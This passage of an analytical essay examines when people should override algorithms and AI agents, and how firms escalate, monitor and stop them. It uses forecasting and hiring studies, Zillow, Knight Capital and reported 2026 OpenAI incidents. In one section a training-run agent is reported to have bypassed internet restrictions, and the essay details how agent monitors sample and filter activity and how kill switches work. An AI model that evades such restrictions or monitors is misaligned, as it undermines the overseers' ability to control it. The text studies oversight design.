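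*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports another large experiment at a spare parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast used by the inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still worked out what to stock. This time human intervention raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. It may have helped that merchants could contribute what they knew about demand without having to calculate the right stock for every store, but this is a guess, because the two experiments involved different tools and decisions.

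Most of the gain came from a small share of the products. Kesavan and colleagues divided 17,476 products into ten groups by how much profit margin they had earned the year before. The top group accounted for 66% of the net gain and the top three for 107%, because merchants' changes reduced profits in some of the lower groups. The chain would therefore have earned slightly more by letting merchants adjust only the top three groups, or 30% of its products, and merchants would have had far fewer forecasts to review. Their changes again helped more on growing products, where they cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 on the paper's scale, than on established products, where the error barely changed.

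### How often an adjustment has to be right

A person who adjusts a forecast adds errors of her own, so she has to remove more error than she adds. Kesavan and colleagues write the algorithm's error as ε and the merchant's adjustment as η. The variance of the final error is then

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The adjustment reduces this variance only if the covariance is negative and larger in magnitude than half of var(η). The merchant must therefore remove more variance by offsetting the algorithm's errors than she adds through her own noise. In this experiment, the merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors, for a net reduction of about 1,768.

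Suppose a firm's forecast is always 200 boxes too high or 200 too low, equally often, and its buyer adjusts it by 100. An adjustment in the right direction cuts the error to 100 boxes, and one in the wrong direction raises it to 300. If accuracy is measured by squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, she has to choose the right direction more than 62.5% of the time to improve the forecast. The threshold is 52.5% for an adjustment of 20 boxes and 75% for one of 200.

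*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies, where planners could change a statistical system's forecasts. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help more, and smaller ones often made forecasts worse, even though the arithmetic above suggests that small adjustments should be easier to get right. Planners probably made large changes only when they had solid information, such as news that a big customer was leaving, and made many small ones because the number looked slightly wrong.

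Direction also mattered. The table shows figures for three manufacturers and one retailer from *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of this research.

| Adjustment | Median error before | Median error after | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upwards | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, downwards | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
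| Retailer, upwards | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downwards | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they were no better than chance at choosing the direction, and their changes doubled the typical error. This comparison is unusually clean for company data because the researchers had the system's forecast, the planners' forecast and the actual demand in every case. Early timing alone doesn't explain the adjustments in the wrong direction. At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed such a mistake also went the wrong way.

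Fildes and colleagues attribute much of the damage to optimism. Sales and marketing staff helped set the final forecasts, and people who have planned a promotion tend to expect it to work. Fildes and colleagues also cite laboratory studies in which people saw patterns in random variation and kept adjusting forecasts even when a screen showed them that this was costing them money. An abstract on the Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab site (2022) describes similar habits in store managers who delayed orders that an automatic system recommended, rushed to order when it recommended nothing, and inflated the quantities when they did follow it.

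### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Recruiters meet the applicants, so they have information that a test lacks, but they also have personal tastes. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. An "exception" occurred when a manager hired an applicant while another with a better rating went unhired.

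Half of these workers whose jobs had ended had stayed 99 days or less, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%. But managers made about 22% of all the exceptions they could have made, and those whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time.

If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires. They did not, and Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. They also compared applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month with those the manager had chosen first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds chosen ahead of them and 4% longer than yellows, though the estimate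 for yellows was imprecise. Managers didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, since more exceptions did not go with higher output at the six firms with data on output per hour.

This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have made an exception. Their results held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and a manager's impression may be more useful when she is hiring an engineer who has to work in a team. Even at these firms, some exceptions were probably good ones.

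### Taking over from a language-model agent

All of these systems produced a score, a forecast or a recommendation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on human intervention with an agent that acts. In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao to work with or without a language-model agent. The agent handled standard requests for the first group, who supervised it and could take over a chat at any time, while still answering more complicated requests themselves. Workers in the other group handled all requests themselves.

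Software monitored the agent's chats and passed some to the worker because either the agent couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated. The researchers compared each kind with similar chats that a person had handled from the start. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5. A repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

| Who took over, and why | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
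|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, after a technical alert | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Worker, after an alert about frustration | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| Worker, before any alert | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (p < 0.1) |
| Nobody | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | No clear change |

Workers recovered the chats that had technical failures, though this took some extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers, who reached them later in the conversation. They also put less effort into helping these customers, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions, although they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think workers saw these chats as already lost. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, they usually did so earlier and the damage was smaller.

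These figures don't directly measure the value of the override right, because they make the comparison with a person who never used the agent rather than with what would have happened if the agent had continued. Takeovers also weren't randomly assigned, and workers may have picked the chats that looked easiest to save. The randomised comparison measures the combined effect of the agent and its supervisors. Across all chats, they cut average duration by 3.2% with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. Ratings fell by 0.41 for standard requests but rose by 0.09 for complicated ones, which were far more common, probably because the agent's help left workers with more attention for them.

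### Information, habit and private interest

Overrides in these studies tended to help when people had information the system lacked, and to hurt when they acted from habit, overconfidence or private interest. This pattern is hard to test because researchers rarely observe people's reasons. They may instead infer those reasons from the results, calling successful overrides informed and failed ones biased.

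A fair test has to predict where people will do well. The spare parts experiments come close, because merchants improved decisions about growing products in the first experiment and again in the second. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes another test, in which a group of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Giving a statistical model more information improved its predictions of these judges' decisions but worsened its predictions for judges who did less well than the algorithm. The successful judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have. The review also reports that departures from an algorithm's sentencing advice varied with the defendant's race, age and marital status, which suggests that bias explains some of them.

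People don't need private information or expertise to improve on an algorithm's decision. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing software that raised a textbook to $23 million, and other software that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw those prices could have corrected them, but so could software with a fixed minimum and maximum price. A firm that relies on people to catch such errors has to pay them to watch for something that happens perhaps once a year.

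A human with better information also has to step in early enough to use it. The Taobao workers could presumably understand an angry customer better than the agent did, but many of them saw the chat too late to help much.

An override can also change how well the algorithm performs later. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the fashion retailer Zalando, and that managers can overrule them. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) points out that such overrides alter the sales data a pricing algorithm learns from. If a manager cancels every discount on a chair, the algorithm gets no data on how many would sell at the lower price. So the manager could be right about this month's price and still leave the firm with a worse algorithm next year. The simple calculation of an override's value omits this effect.

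### The average across 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would be at about the 41st percentile of the better party's results.

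People often misquote this result. Martech Zone, for example, writes that combinations do worse than either humans or AI alone. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 80%, and the two together 77%. The combination beats the person by seven percentage points, but Vaccaro and colleagues would count it as a loss of three because they compare it with the better of the two alone. That comparison is right for a firm that could let the AI decide, but too strict for one that has to keep a human in charge and only wants to know whether the AI helps that person.

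Combinations of people and AI did better on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, and on tasks that involved creating content, according to MIT Sloan. Where the AI alone was better, giving people the final decision made the results worse. For example, an AI working alone identified fake reviews with 73% accuracy (Clark, 2024, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*). A person who is worse than the AI at a task is usually also bad at judging when the AI is wrong.

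These experiments ended before firms began to use language-model agents widely, and AI has since become much better at many tasks. There are probably fewer tasks now where an unaided person outperforms the AI, so letting people make the final decision in every case should make decisions worse more often. The bargaining game in which players diluted the AI's suggestions is consistent with this. But the merchants who adjusted forecasts at the spare parts chain earned more profit than full automation did, and Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers added value when they handled only cases where the AI's confidence was low. The average result is therefore a poor guide to arrangements that use people selectively.

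### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, spent three years and more than $1 billion on Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold houses, with an algorithm helping to set the prices. In November 2021 Zillow announced it would close the business, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter. Press reports said the company had limited its pricing staff's freedom to change the algorithm's figures, and the case has become a standard example of what happens when people can't overrule an algorithm.

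A closer account suggests almost the reverse, that people overruled the algorithm upwards to meet a growth target. Parker and Putzier (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* that in early 2021 the business was far behind its target for house purchases and behind its rival Opendoor. Managers responded with a plan, nicknamed Project Ketchup by employees, under which Zillow offered prices well above the market value estimated by its algorithm and analysts. Purchases rose from about 3,800 houses in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third, according to passages of the report quoted by the blog Views by the Bay (2021).

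A Bank of America review of more than 300 Zillow houses, described in Fortune (2021), also suggests that the company overpaid. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied an average increase of 27% a year since the previous sale, while prices in the city had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years. The comparison is imperfect because Austin's market was especially hot during the pandemic. It also can't show how much of the excess came from the algorithm and how much from Project Ketchup.

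Zillow's chief executive said the company had been unable to predict future prices accurately enough to make buying and reselling homes a safe business (Mind Matters, 2021). Buyers' tastes had changed during the pandemic, when many began to prioritize space and location in unusual ways. An analyst with the same sales data might not have predicted this change any better than the algorithm did.

Sellers also knew more about their houses than Zillow did. Suppose three houses look identical in the data, and the algorithm values each at $300,000. They are actually worth $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000, so the algorithm is right on average. If only the owner of the worst house accepts, Zillow loses $20,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that only about 10% of serious sellers took Zillow's offers, so those who accepted could easily have been the ones whose houses were overvalued. A human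 reviewer could have reduced the loss by inspecting the house in person, but probably not by checking the price on a screen.

Renovation was also a problem. Inman (2021) relays contractors' complaints that Zillow paid less than its competitors, and some gave its houses the lowest priority or stopped working for it. An employee said each house cost $225 a day to hold. At that rate, a 90-day delay on all 9,680 houses from the third quarter would have cost about $196 million, even if Zillow had paid the right price for every one. Inman also reports that managers had accepted some losses as part of Project Ketchup.

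The case therefore doesn't prove that a right to override would have saved the business. Zillow Offers never gave its pricing staff the final say, and managers exceeded valuations that included the staff's own. Staff with the power to change offers might have prevented some bad purchases by lowering them. But if the firm had kept rewarding staff for buying more houses, they could just as easily have raised offers.

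### Designing the right to override

Unrestricted override lets people apply their habits as well as their knowledge. It suits decisions where they have outperformed the system, as the merchants did for products with growing sales. The firm can identify those decisions by copying Kesavan and Kushwaha's method. When the buyer wants to change an order, the firm lets the agent's choice stand in a random fifth of cases, then compares the results with those of the orders the buyer changed. It would need to exempt orders that could do serious damage.

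A firm can also require a reason for every override. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against Your Better Judgment?*, surveyed 149 forecasters and concluded that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited adjustments and made managers justify them in writing. In the example of 1,000 orders, suppose writing a reason costs $10 of the reviewer's time. She gives up 3 of her 30 useful corrections because they aren't worth the trouble, but she spoils 2% of good orders instead of 5%. The value of her right to override rises from $6,000 to $13,940. The firm can also learn from the reasons what the agent is missing. If she keeps writing that a supplier closes in August, someone can add the closure to the agent's data.

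Requiring buyers to give written reasons for overrides works only if bad overrides are harder to justify than good ones. "Long relationship with this supplier" could mean that the buyer has valuable knowledge or a friendship, and a confident person can always write something plausible. The firm would have to check now and then which reasons led to better results.

Capping the size of overrides limits the damage any one of them can do. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were also much more willing to use a forecasting model when they could change its predictions slightly. But a cap blocks the large changes that planners made for good reasons and allows the small ones that often did harm. A firm that adopts a cap mainly to make staff comfortable may therefore lose accuracy.

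Limiting the number of overrides avoids this problem. A Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines tested this in a randomised experiment with 553 workers. Some workers couldn't change the algorithm's stocking recommendations, some could change them freely, and some could reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. With the limit, workers cut inventory by 1.28% without reducing sales, because they chose the products more carefully. The benefits were largest for experienced workers and, again, for growing products. A limit of two would be too tight on a day when the algorithm got ten products wrong, so the firm would need a way to lift it.

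A firm can also allow overrides only on cases that the system flags as doubtful. Suppose the system flags 200 of the 1,000 orders, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. The same reviewer then corrects 24 orders, spoils 8 correct ones and costs $1,000 in review time, for a net gain of $19,800. If the system flagged 200 orders at random, the gain would be only $1,200, so nearly all the benefit comes from how well it chooses the cases.

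The weakness of this design is that people can't act on information the system lacks unless the system flags the decision. At Taobao, workers took over 1,362 chats before the software had raised an alert, and those customers gave better ratings than the frustrated customers whom the software passed on late. If the furniture maker's buyer hears on the radio that supplier B's factory has burned down, the agent may still not flag its next order from B. She should be able to cancel that order anyway, and writing down why would take her only a few seconds.

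## Which cases return to a human, and how fast execution can be stopped

The buyer who cancels an order after hearing about a factory fire acts on her own initiative, but she usually relies on the agent to send her doubtful orders. The firm therefore needs a rule for which cases the agent should escalate. It also needs a way to halt the agent when it goes wrong and could place many more bad orders.

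### When a referral pays

Let p be the chance that the agent decides a case wrongly, q the chance that the reviewer does, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of the review, including any delay. If the agent decides alone, the expected loss is pL. If it refers the case, the expected cost is qL + c. The firm should therefore refer the case when

(p − q)L > c

If p is 2%, q is 1% and c is $6, a review saves on average 1% of L, the loss from an error, so it pays when L is more than $600. If q is 1.8%, the threshold rises to $3,000. A reviewer who is no better than the agent should see no cases. The loss can be much smaller than the value of the order. An $8,000 order of boxes in the wrong size may cost the firm only $500 if the supplier takes them back.

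Using an agent's average error rate to decide which orders to refer to a human can select the wrong ones. Suppose the agent gets 1% of routine orders and 11% of unfamiliar orders wrong. If 90% of orders are routine, its average error rate is 2%. If a human reviewer gets 1% of both kinds wrong and each review costs $6, referring a routine order is never worthwhile, however large it is, but referring an unfamiliar one is worthwhile whenever more than $60 is at stake.

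The rule also treats all errors as equally costly. The better reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 orders raised the share of wrong orders from 5% to 6.75%, so under this rule she would review no orders, even though her reviews gained the firm $6,000. When the costs of errors differ that much, the firm has to compare expected losses instead of error rates.

### The reject option and learning to defer

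Engineers first studied this problem in machines that read printed characters. In a 1970 paper, C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should decline to classify a character, known as the reject option. It should accept its most probable reading only if that probability exceeds a threshold, which depends on the cost of a rejection relative to that of an error. Chow's rule is the case where q is zero, so the agent refers anything with p above c/L. If a review costs $6 and an error costs $600, the agent refers any case it has more than a 1% chance of getting wrong.

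Human reviewers also make mistakes, sometimes on the same cases as the machine. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed "learning to defer", which Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed further. These methods train a model together with its rule for referring cases, using records of the human's decisions. Suppose the agent misreads 10% of smudged invoices and the buyer misreads 12%, while the agent misjudges 3% of offers from new suppliers and the buyer only 0.5%. A rule based only on the agent's uncertainty would send her the invoices first. A system trained on her past decisions would keep the invoices and send her any new supplier's offer where an error would cost more than $240.

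To get this improvement, the firm needs a record of the buyer's decisions on every kind of case, including those the agent would normally handle itself. That record goes out of date when someone else takes over her job.

Both approaches require the agent to estimate its chance of error accurately. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and that correcting this usually takes specialized techniques. If the agent puts its chance of error at 1% when it is really 5%, it will keep a case with $500 at stake, although a $6 review by someone with a 1% error rate would reduce the expected loss by $20. The firm can check for overconfidence by grouping past orders by the agent's stated confidence and counting how many in each group turned out badly. If 5% of the orders rated 99% safe did, the firm should use 5% as the chance of error for such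 orders.

### When the human decides what to hand over

Sometimes the person chooses which cases the agent gets. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models someone who either makes a decision herself or hands it to an agent that acts without review. She can base that choice only on what she sees, so she must make the same choice for cases that look the same to her. The agent sees different facts and also lacks some relevant ones.

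One of their examples is a flight-booking agent, illustrated here with invented figures. Only the traveller knows whether a trip is business or personal, and only the agent knows whether fares are in a quiet or peak season. The four combinations are equally common, and the task is to set the most she should pay.

| Trip | Right limit | Traveller alone | Agent built for all trips | Agent built for personal trips |
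|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, quiet season | $200 | $300 | $400 | $200 |
| Personal, peak season | $400 | $300 | $500 | $400 |
| Business, quiet season | $600 | $600 | $400 | $200 |
| Business, peak season | $600 | $600 | $500 | $400 |

The agent built for all trips has the smallest average squared error possible with its information, but the traveller never uses it because she does better alone on both personal and business trips. The agent built for personal trips does very badly on business trips, but she would give it every personal trip and book the business trips herself, so every limit would be right.

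Greenwood and colleagues prove that, when each works with its human, the best delegate can outperform the best stand-alone agent by any factor. Finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist when the human or the agent observes only a few features. A designer could instead repeatedly retrain the agent on the cases people give it. In simulations, this often worked quite well but did not always find the best design. Retraining could not begin in the flight example, because the traveller gives the first agent no cases.

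For the furniture maker, this means judging an agent on the orders it will handle itself. If the agent refers every new supplier to the buyer, its poor judgement of new suppliers does no harm beyond the extra work of reviewing them.

### Cases the agent never refers

If an agent mistakes an unusual order for a routine one, the order never reaches the buyer's queue. The firm can find such cases by reviewing some of the orders the agent did not flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI gives further review to a random 5% of the agent activity that passes its first filter. Activity from the company's most advanced training runs and internal coding agents skips that filter and goes straight to review by another AI model.

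If a firm did this with 10,000 unflagged orders, it would review 500 of them for $3,000. If 1% of the unflagged orders were wrong, the sample would catch about five of the 100 errors. A random sample catches few errors, but it lets the firm estimate the overall error rate. If the reviewers found no errors in the 500 orders, the firm could be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.6%.

### When the queue is too long

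Referring a case to a human helps only if someone reviews it in time. If 5,000 cases are waiting and staff can review 50 a week, the last one waits 100 weeks. A supplier's offer would expire long before then, which has the same effect as refusing it.

Waiting times rise sharply as the number of incoming cases approaches what reviewers can handle. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and review times, if a reviewer can handle 50 cases a week and 40 arrive, a case takes a tenth of a week on average from arrival to decision. If 49 arrive, the average is a full week, and at 50 or more the backlog tends to grow without limit.

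According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of these after AI systems have filtered and summarised them. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people review roughly one transcript in a million or fewer. The AI filter therefore makes nearly all of the escalation decisions. This may work well if it reliably picks the worst cases, but the firm has to test the filter as carefully as it tests the agent.

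A shortage of reviewers also raises the real cost of a review. If the staff can handle only 50 cases, they should take those where a review saves the most. Suppose the fiftieth of these would save $200 on average. Any further case would take its place, so it is worth referring only if a review would save more than $200. With p at 2% and q at 1%, the threshold rises from $600 to $20,000.

Overload can also make reviewers worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a span of control from management research and ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The number depends on the task, and they expect critical work to need closer and more expensive oversight. If a heavier load raises a reviewer's error rate from 1% to 1.8%, fewer cases are worth her reviewing.

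A firm that asks for too many reviews also slows down its agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

### What a slow stop costs

Escalation deals with one case at a time. When the agent itself is faulty, the loss before a halt is

rate of action × loss per action × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

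An agent that places one bad order an hour, at a loss of $50 each, loses $400 over an eight-hour day. Its owner can wait until closing time to discover the problem, but the owner of a trading system has far less time.

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying its findings. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began with an incomplete software update.

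Knight was preparing for a new retail-order programme at the New York Stock Exchange. From 27 July its technicians installed new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed a server and nobody checked. That server still held "Power Peg", a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on, so the signal that started the new function on the other seven servers started Power Peg on this one.

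The router split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. Power Peg originally stopped once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded and did not retest Power Peg. On 1 August the eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that another part of Knight's system had already recorded as complete. All of those trades came from only 212 parent orders.

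Knight had a warning 89 minutes before the market opened. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so employees couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

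Knight's staff could see early on that something was wrong, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so they looked for the fault while it kept trading. At one point they reversed the latest change, often a sensible response to a software fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But only the new code had kept the reused flag from starting Power Peg, so removing it gave those seven servers the same fault as the eighth.

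On average, the router made about 89,000 trades a minute at a loss of $115 each, or roughly $10.2 million a minute. These averages only spread the total loss evenly over time, because the actual loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. At the average rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

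An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than any employee could. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 stocks and sold $3.15 billion more than it bought in 74 others. If these unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, already required such limits. Brokers with direct market access must have controls reasonably designed to stop orders from going out if they exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, but it had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would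 happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million, about what it lost every 70 seconds during the malfunction, to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, also require a kill switch. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all venues. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. A throttle must disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, and the strategy stays off until a designated employee switches it back on.

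| Control | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order breaks a preset limit | Blocks the order |
| Throttle | A strategy repeats too many times | Disables the strategy |
| Kill switch | Someone at the firm decides to use it | Cancels unexecuted orders |
| Exchange circuit breaker | A price moves too far | Pauses trading for everyone |

A kill switch might not have helped Knight much, because its employees could still have spent 45 minutes looking for the fault before using it. A throttle would have taken effect without their intervention. None of these controls gets rid of shares the firm has already bought.

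Circuit breakers protect the market more than the firm. In August 2012, the breakers for individual US stocks paused trading after a 10% move within five minutes. Of the 154 stocks that Knight's router traded, only 37 moved by more than 10% over the whole episode. Breakers triggered by price moves can easily miss a firm that is making ruinous losses at nearly normal prices.

### The flash crash of 2010

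On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that a large investor had started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The investor had set its algorithm to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders raised that volume by passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, so the algorithm sold faster.

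The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The pause gave buyers a moment to return, and the timing suggests that it helped, although there is no way to test what would have happened without it.

Many individual shares kept falling. Sudden price moves had automatically paused trading firms' own systems, and staff were working out whether it was safe to continue. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together their pauses left few buyers in the market. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The market-wide circuit breaker never went off, because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%.

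Regulators then introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks. They later lowered the first market-wide threshold to a 7% fall, now measured on the S&P 500. A lower threshold halts trading earlier in a crash but also interrupts more ordinary trading.

### An alert in 15 minutes, a stop after two and a half hours

AI agents usually act more slowly than Knight's router, but people can take just as long to decide how to respond. In an incident at OpenAI in September 2026, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about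 whether it should have been stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Roughly 168 minutes passed in total, 150 of them after a human had started looking at the problem. Detecting it twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes.

In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an ID, which the software running the model checks before producing more output. Once a job is terminated, by a person or automatically, the system refuses its requests. The delay comes from a cache that helps handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it. OpenAI keeps the stop mechanism outside the code of individual jobs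 because researchers change that code too often for it to hold a critical safeguard.

This shortens only the last part of the response. If staff again took two and a half hours to decide, a 35-second stop would barely change the total response time.

Earlier alerts don't guarantee that staff will stop an agent either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a previous incident, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its improved monitoring. Business Today reports that the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the most serious step. That is plenty of time to act, but a replay can't show whether on-call staff would have done so.

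A firm can make part of the decision to pause an agent in advance. Suppose a pause costs $500 in lost work, an alert has a one-in-ten chance of being genuine, and a real fault would cost $10,000 before anyone found the cause. Pausing avoids an average loss of $1,000 per alert, so staff should pause the agent first and investigate afterwards, even though nine pauses in ten will be unnecessary. The firm could write this rule into its procedures, or have the software pause the agent if nobody has resolved an alert after ten minutes.

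### Delays, veto windows and reversal

A stop limits how many bad actions follow the first one. For an agent that makes few but expensive decisions, it is often better to hold each decision for a while before it takes effect. The furniture maker could collect its agent's orders during the day and send them all at five o'clock. A duplicate order that looked normal at ten would then be easy to spot next to the original. Suppose 2% of orders are wrong, half of those errors are found during the wait, and catching one saves $200. The delay then saves an average of $2 an order, so it is worthwhile if waiting costs less than that. Such a delay would be useless for a trading algorithm whose prices are out of date within a second.

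A veto window helps only if someone reviews the decision before the window closes. In the September incident, 18 minutes passed before human review began, so a 15-minute window would already have closed.

The agent's error rate determines whether unread orders should go out or lapse. In a firm where a good order is worth $50 and a bad one loses $1,000, sending an unread order gains $29 on average if 2% of orders are bad. A veto window, which lets orders go out unless someone stops them, then makes more sense than requiring approval. If 10% are bad, sending an unread order loses $55 on average, so it should lapse. The firm might use a veto window for its regular suppliers and require approval for new ones if the agent makes more errors with them.

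Mistakes that are cheap to undo are good candidates for reversal. If the agent has ordered the wrong pens for 40 employees, returning them at $5 each costs $200, and halting all purchasing for a day could easily cost more. For agents that delegate to other agents, Tomašev and colleagues make reversibility the deciding factor in how to respond to a failed task. If the task is reversible, the system may automatically reassign it to another agent. If it is irreversible and critical, the system should immediately terminate it or call in a human.

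Whether a mistake can be reversed often depends on other people, because the other side of a bad trade usually wants to keep it. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the collapse. Someone who had sold at half the earlier price could not undo the sale. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks.

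### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do more harm than letting it finish the task badly. If somebody stops the furniture maker's agent after it has cancelled the contract with the old box supplier but before it has signed the new one, the factory runs out of boxes. A trader who stops an algorithm after it has bought shares, but before it has made the sale meant to offset the risk, is left with the risk.

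Suppose an agent needs another 20 minutes to complete a task, and sorting out the half-finished task would cost $3,000. If a fault in the agent is losing the firm $50 a minute, letting it finish costs only $1,000. If the fault is losing $500 a minute, letting it finish costs $10,000, so the firm should stop it immediately and sort out the half-finished task. Someone facing an unfamiliar fault won't know these figures exactly, but she can usually tell whether the losses are growing.

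Switching agents partway through a task also adds overhead and wastes work, according to Tomašev and colleagues. They warn that a task could pass back and forth between two barely qualified agents, and suggest measures such as a cooling-off period before it can be reassigned again.

A stop system can also fail. OpenAI's system refuses all requests if its central service becomes unavailable, a design that engineers call "fail-closed". This prevents agents from running unsupervised during an outage, but it also interrupts every healthy job. That is probably acceptable for research. A firm whose agent manages live trades would need a second system, or a person, to close the open positions.

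How much harm it does to stop an agent partway depends largely on the order of its steps. If an agent replacing a factory's box supplier signs the new supplier before it cancels the old one, someone can stop it at any point and the factory will still have boxes, though it may receive twice as many as it needs.

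## How firms lose the ability to intervene

A buyer can stop an agent halfway through a change of supplier only if she notices the problem, can get into the ordering system and knows how to finish the change herself. The firm can give her the right to intervene by adding one line to its rules, but her ability to intervene depends on six things that cost money to maintain, and the firm can lose any of them without changing the rule.

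| What she needs | How the firm loses it | What happens when she steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Nobody reads the terms the agent agrees | She doesn't know which deliveries suppliers have promised |
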